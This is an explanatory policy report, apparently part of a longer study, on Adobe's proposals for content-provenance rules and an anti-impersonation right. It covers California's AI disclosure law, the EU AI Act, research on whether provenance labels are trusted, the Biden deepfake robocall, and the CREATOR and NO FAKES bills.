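| 2 August 2026 | Makers of AI generators with over a million monthly users | Embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio; offer a visible label and a free detection tool |
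| 1 January 2027 | Social networks, search engines and similar services with over two million monthly users | Detect and display provenance data, and not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | Websites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a model that omits the hidden mark |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Embed the device's details and the time by default |

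State and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Voters and candidates cannot sue under the act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

The platform rule is close to the preservation duty Rao asked for, though it takes effect two months after the 2026 midterms. It would help the campaign in the flood example, but less than Rao might have hoped. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), a platform must not knowingly strip a digital signature or "system provenance data" that follows a widely adopted standard, if keeping it is technically feasible. System provenance data excludes anything reasonably traceable to a particular user. The platform must tell the voter whether a signature exists, but the act does not expressly require it to show who signed.

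This protects photographers who fear reprisals. It also means that a platform might comply without displaying the campaign's name, which is what the voter most needs to know. When a user reposts the picture as a screenshot, the platform has nothing to preserve. The camera rule exempts devices first produced for sale before 2028, so it will reduce the number of people who cannot sign only as they replace their phones.

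These details may change. In early August 2026, legislators were still considering two bills. SB 1000 would extend the act to AI generators of any size and drop the visible label. AB 2713 would rework the platform duties and protect provenance data when users download a file.

Adobe has kept pressing for provenance rules. A separate California law requires political advertisers to disclose substantial use of AI, and in April 2025 the state's campaign regulator held a panel on how to catch those who don't. Hartman (2025), in *Detecting AI in Campaign Advertisements Panel Report*, records that Adobe's Katie Brooke and Andrew Kaback said credentials might work best if the Legislature mandated them. They conceded that a credential omits any edit made in software that has not adopted the standard. They also said many political advertisements probably carry credentials already, even if unintentionally,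 because their makers use Adobe tools. Such credentials could help investigators, but they weaken Adobe's assurance that creators choose whether to sign their work.

James O'Brien, a Berkeley computer scientist with no reported stake in the product, told the same panel that provenance might be the most useful form of labelling. He thought it would be reliable only if the law required it and people handled the image under a secure chain of custody, like criminal evidence, which rarely happens with campaign photographs.

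### Europe marks the source

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, with lighter rules for evident art and satire. In a statement published with *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, the chairs of the group that drafted the EU's code of practice on marking said the marking rules would apply from 2 August 2026 and were aligned with California's. The European Commission had proposed extra time for generators already on the market, so the rules may not have applied to products like Firefly from that date.

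Rao had told the CSIS audience that Europe was looking at provenance requirements for media distributed by social platforms. Article 50 instead imposes duties on those who build and use AI systems. It does not require a social network to preserve the credential on a genuine photograph, so it does not solve the problem in the flood example.

### Do people believe the labels?

A provenance law would only give voters information, even if it worked perfectly. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Parsons and several academic and Adobe colleagues tested how people respond to that information. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance details. The details often led participants to trust deceptive media less, especially when the details revealed that someone had combined several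 images. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest media.

The first result supports Rao's remedy, but the second shows its risk. If platforms damage some credentials and software leaves gaps in others, people could come to doubt real pictures, which is what Rao most feared. That risk strengthens the case for a duty to preserve credentials, and it is a reason not to teach the public to distrust unmarked media before that duty works.

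Labels on fakes have a different weakness, which is that a video can still influence people who know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the video's influence, but some participants who accepted that it was fake still relied on it when judging the person. These were controlled experiments, and people scrolling through a feed would probably pay less attention to a warning. The Broadcast Law Blog described an attack ad in the 2026 Texas Senate race that showed a convincing AI version of the Democrat James Talarico, with the disclosure in small type in one corner.

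### Adobe's interest in the rules

Adobe would gain from almost everything it asked for. It had already built Content Credentials into its products and ran no major social network, so most of the new work would fall on other companies. Rao spoke openly about uses unrelated to elections. He told the CSIS audience that creative professionals, Adobe's core customers, wanted to distinguish their work from that of "robots". He told the Senate that the same technology could help artists get credit, claim copyright and keep their work out of AI training.

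However, the C2PA standard is free to use, and Adobe's competitors belong to the Content Authenticity Initiative. A campaign could comply with a signing mandate without buying Photoshop. California's act refers to widely adopted specifications without naming C2PA, so a rival standard could qualify.

Adobe's interest is therefore a better reason to doubt its claims about performance than to reject the preservation duty. According to Hartman's summary, Brooke and Kaback told the California regulator that credentials "cannot be faked or mimicked", but a forger can validly sign a photograph of a staged event. The preservation duty doesn't depend on that claim, because it only requires a platform to keep information that the person who posted the picture chose to give.

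## What would Rao's anti-impersonation right do, and would it cover an election deepfake?

At a Senate intellectual property subcommittee hearing on AI and copyright on 12 July 2023, Rao asked Congress for provenance rules and a new right to sue people who use AI to impersonate artists. He proposed the right to protect artists' livelihoods, not elections. But he sometimes described it so broadly that it seemed to cover anyone's face or voice, so it might also apply to a deepfake of a candidate.

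### Why copyright was not enough

Copyright protects a picture but not the style of the person who drew it, so someone who draws a different poster in an illustrator's style usually does not infringe her copyright. According to Meyer, Rao argued that this gap had mattered little while close imitation took skill and time, but that generative AI had changed that.

In the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on Marvel films, testified that AI companies had trained on almost all her work and used her name thousands of times without asking or paying her. She wanted Congress to require companies to get artists' consent before training on their work and to pay them for it.

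Rao's remedy put few limits on AI training. He supported a "Do Not Train" tag for artists who wanted to opt out, but argued that AI needs large datasets to be accurate and unbiased. In his written answers after the hearing, he presented the anti-impersonation right as a way to keep that data available while letting artists act against people who misuse the resulting tools. This compromise suited Adobe, which sells software to artists and also builds AI models.

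### What an artist would have to show

Rao called his proposal the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, or FAIR Act. It would let an artist sue someone who intentionally used an AI tool to impersonate the artist's work for commercial gain. Rao left the exact legal test to Congress and suggested that working it out might take six months.

In his written testimony, Rao also asked for statutory damages, sums fixed by law that a winning artist can collect without proving a loss, but he gave no figures. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told the senators that such damages attract "opportunistic lawyers". He preferred compensation for actual losses, along with court orders to stop the conduct. We think Rao had the better argument for individual artists, who can rarely show which commissions an imitator took from them. But a fixed sum for each image could produce enormous awards when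 a generator makes hundreds in an afternoon, so the law would need to cap them.

Rao was less consistent about what the right would protect. In his opening statement to the senators, it covered an artist's "style or likeness". He used similar words in the introduction to his written testimony, but in the detailed proposal the right covered an artist's work and style, and he suggested a separate federal right of publicity for likenesses. In his written answers, he mostly referred to "work or style". In his September 2023 article for BSA, he instead wrote "work or likeness" and said artists should stay free to "evolve and innovate style". But in an Adobe blog post that same month, which The Fashion Law quoted at length, he wrote that the right should stop people from impersonating an artist's style.

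These differences would decide whether a politician could use the law. An election deepfake usually copies a person's face and voice, which are part of their likeness, so a right limited to artistic style would not help a candidate. A right of publicity already gives people some control over commercial use of their likeness, but in the United States it comes mostly from state law, and Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music Group told the hearing that the state laws are inconsistent.

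MediaPost's *Adobe Proposes Anti-Impersonation Law Based On AI, Expands Access To Firefly* reported that Rao said the right would apply to everyone, and the transcript confirms it. Sag had just argued that ordinary people need protection from deepfakes as much as celebrities do, and Rao replied that an impersonation right "would apply to everybody", including Sag. But he then returned to artists losing work to AI, and said the law should focus on people who impersonate someone for "some commercial benefit". His written testimony and answers gave the right only to artists. We therefore read the remark as a broad spoken reply, not as his settled proposal.

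### An illustrator and a robocall

With the anti-impersonation right, Rao had in mind a seller who types a living illustrator's name into an image generator and sells prints of the results online. By comparison, the best-known American election deepfake of 2024 was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. Thousands of New Hampshire voters received it two days before the state's January primary. It urged them to save their votes for November, as though voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in the general election.

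| Element | Prints in an illustrator's style | Biden robocall |
|---|---|---|
| A person entitled to sue | Yes, the illustrator | Only if the right covers everybody |
| Something the right protects | Yes, if it covers style | Only if it covers likeness |
| Use of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to impersonate | Yes, if the artist can prove it | Yes |
| Commercial gain | Yes | Doubtful |

The illustrator has a strong claim, but two difficulties remain. The first is proving intent. McKay, in *Adobe Proposes New FAIR Act to Protect Artists in Age of AI*, pointed out that this might require AI companies to store users' prompts, which would reduce their privacy. A seller who advertises prints "in the style of" a named artist supplies the evidence, but a more careful seller would leave the name out of the advertisement and delete the prompt.

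The second difficulty is what counts as impersonation. Rao's example was someone who typed in an artist's name and "passed off the output" for financial benefit. This could mean that the right applies only if the seller misleads buyers about who made the picture. If so, labelling the prints as AI imitations might be a defence, even though they could still take sales from the illustrator. Rao's concern about artists losing income suggests that he wanted the right to cover labelled imitations too, but he did not say so clearly.

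The version of the right in Rao's written testimony would not cover the robocall, because Biden was not an artist and the call did not copy an artistic style. Even if the right covered everyone's likeness, commercial gain would be hard to show. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the call, said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The magician he paid $150 to make the audio did profit, but a court would have to stretch the idea of commercial gain to treat the call like a sale of imitation art, since it was about voting and sold nothing to its listeners.

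The authorities used telephone and election law instead. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, because the calls displayed someone else's phone number. Lingo Telecom, which carried them, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify the caller information properly. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The League of Women Voters also sued under the Voting Rights Act and other laws.

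These laws address the harm to voters more directly than Rao's right would. His proposal would let the impersonated person sue, but not the people the call might have kept from voting, and damages awarded months later could not restore a missed vote.

Harleston objected to the commercial test at the hearing. He said commercial gain was "not always the proper standard", because musicians had suffered from fake recordings of lyrics they would never have sung. The test is also a poor fit for other deepfakes, including those of candidates, because a false statement can ruin a reputation even if its maker earns nothing.

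Election deepfakes came up that day when Senator Amy Klobuchar described a fake video in which Senator Elizabeth Warren appeared to say that members of one party should not be allowed to vote. When Klobuchar asked Rao about the future of local newspapers, he said they needed a way to prove that their pictures were real. In his written testimony, he likewise offered provenance as the answer to deepfakes and discussed the impersonation right separately.

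### Should the user or the toolmaker pay?

Meyer objected that Rao's proposal would benefit Adobe and its competitors by targeting the impersonator rather than the company that supplied the AI. Rao's answers to the Senate support this reading. He wrote that a person who misuses a tool to impersonate an artist should be accountable, but that liability for the tool itself should "typically be decided on a contractual basis" between its provider and the user. Adobe promised to cover business customers' legal costs over Firefly's output, and Rao thought customers should be free to choose other arrangements.

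An illustrator is not a party to the contract between Adobe and its customer, so it does little for her. If thousands of people each sell a few imitations, she must find and sue them one at a time, and many will have little money. Klobuchar noted that people like Ortiz do not have a general counsel and cannot easily bring a major lawsuit. Statutory damages would make small cases more worthwhile, but only against sellers who can pay.

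Rao's defence was that Adobe had trained Firefly on licensed stock images and other material it considered safe, which he said made style impersonation less likely. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, argued more generally that whether an imitation is improper depends partly on what the user does with it, which a toolmaker may have no way of knowing.

We think Brooks's argument justifies protecting the maker of a general image generator when a customer secretly misuses it, but not a company that builds or promotes a tool to imitate a particular artist. Rao's proposal did not clearly separate the two, but later bills tried to.

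### What happened to the idea

Rao left Adobe before any of the three bills below reached its present form. Adobe continued to ask for a right covering artistic style, and it backed the first two bills.

| Bill | What it protects | Is commercial gain required? | Furthest known stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (2024) | Likeness and voice | Aimed at commercial misuse | Expired in January 2025 |
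| CREATOR Act (2026) | Visual artists' style | Not always | Introduced in the House |
| NO FAKES Act (2026 version) | Anyone's likeness and voice | No | Approved by a Senate committee |

Representative Darrell Issa introduced the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act in December 2024. Adobe's *An artist’s style is precious* (2024) welcomed it that week as an encouraging step, but the bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later. In *Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, sponsored content on Axios, Adobe supported the bill's protection of artists' voices and likenesses but wanted a broader right that also covered style.

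The CREATOR Act is much closer to what Rao described. Representatives Beth Van Duyne, Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee introduced it on 2 June 2026, and the House sent it to its Judiciary Committee. Adobe championed it, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026). Louise Pentland, Rao's successor, told Axios that the bill would legally distinguish inspiration from impersonation.

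The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026) requires an artist to show that someone intentionally used AI to imitate their distinctive visual characteristics. The result must also be likely to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work. The print seller could therefore be liable even with honest labels, if the prints are likely to affect that market. Statutory damages for an intentional commercial violation start at $10,000 per work, so a seller of 20 different prints could owe at least $200,000.

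The bill's definition of style also addresses an old objection, that artists learn by imitating each other. Brooks told the 2023 hearing that it isn't easy to separate free experimentation with style from improper use. Rao answered that artists who build on a style in a unique way and sell the work under their own names should be free to continue. The bill protects only a combination of features that appears consistently in an artist's public work and that the public associates with that artist. It excludes genres, artistic movements and common styles.

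This is narrower than owning a style outright, but it leaves juries with difficult judgments. An illustrator who is little known, or who changes style often, may struggle to show that the public associates any combination of features with her. Van Duyne told Axios that an ordinary observer could recognise an imitation. Clarke wanted an independent arbitrator to assess artists' claims, but the bill does not create one.

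Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) says the bill targets deliberate commercial impersonation and does not restrict fan work. But the bill's text makes "publicly distributing" an imitation a ground for liability, defines distribution to include free online posts, and has no specific exception for fan work. A court might read the surrounding language as limiting the rule to commercial conduct, and the statutory damages apply only to commercial cases. But a fan who posts free AI pictures could still face a lawsuit if the pictures affected the artist's market.

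The bill also resolves Meyer's objection mostly in the toolmakers' favour. A company that provides a general AI system would be liable for doing so only if it both deliberately configured the system to imitate a particular artist and expressly advertised that ability. Artists also could not sue under the bill solely over how a company trained its model.

Websites that host users' pictures get a safe harbour from liability if they name an agent to receive complaints, promptly remove pictures after a valid notice, and have a policy for banning repeat offenders. They do not have to look for imitations themselves. Van Duyne said technology platforms largely supported the bill because one federal framework would be easier to follow than many state laws.

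Adobe's own example shows how hard these rules may be to apply. An AI company, rather than an anonymous user, approached Philadelphia illustrator Fabiola Lara with imitations of her work to show off its technology. If the company showed the pictures only to Lara, she would have to argue that a private sales pitch was commercial exploitation.

The CREATOR Act would not cover the Biden robocall because it applies only to still images. It also usually would not cover a fake photograph of a candidate, because copying a person's face is different from copying an artist's style.

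### The bill that would reach the robocall

Several senators who took part in the 2023 hearing introduced the NO FAKES Act, including Klobuchar, Marsha Blackburn, Thom Tillis and Chris Coons, who chaired the hearing. McDermott (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the latest version on 18 June 2026. The committee sent an amended text to the full Senate on 24 June. We know of no later vote on it.

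The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual control over highly realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. It covers sound recordings and does not require commercial gain, so Biden could have sued Kramer under it. But the fixed damages are only $5,000 per work when an individual is responsible, or $25,000 for most companies, and a court could treat one recording sent to thousands of phones as one work. Biden could seek more by proving greater losses, and a court could add punitive damages for fraud or malice. Voters could not sue under the bill, although it would leave in place state laws on election deepfakes.

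A right this broad raises free-speech problems that Rao's commercial test would mostly have avoided. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long argued that publicity rights can conflict with free speech, and that people may lose control of their identities if they can sign those rights away. The bill partly meets her second concern by barring living people from transferring the right permanently and limiting licences to ten years. The CREATOR Act, by contrast, would let artists assign their style rights to a company.

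In 2024, Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, raised free-speech objections to an early draft of the NO FAKES Act. In written answers to senators, Ramsey (2024) noted that the draft made it unlawful merely to produce a replica without consent. She recommended a takedown system that let users contest removals, and a safe harbour for companies that ran one properly. The 2026 version includes both, and its rule on replicas applies only when someone makes one available to the public. It also exempts news, commentary, satire and parody.

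Those exemptions may not protect political speech in time. If a comedian posts an AI parody of a candidate ten days before an election, the candidate's lawyers could send a takedown notice. The platform must then remove the video as soon as practicable to keep its safe harbour. The comedian can contest the removal with a notarised statement, but the platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, after the election is over. The bill sets a $25,000 penalty for each knowingly false notice, but this would not apply to a campaign that honestly believed a harsh parody was unlawful.

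Attack ads would be harder to judge. The ad that showed Texas viewers an AI version of James Talarico carried a small disclosure, but under the bill, labelling a video as AI-made is no defence. The ad's makers would have to show that it was genuine commentary, criticism or satire. The bill would help candidates fight convincing fakes, but judges would have to decide during campaigns which attacks on a politician are legitimate.
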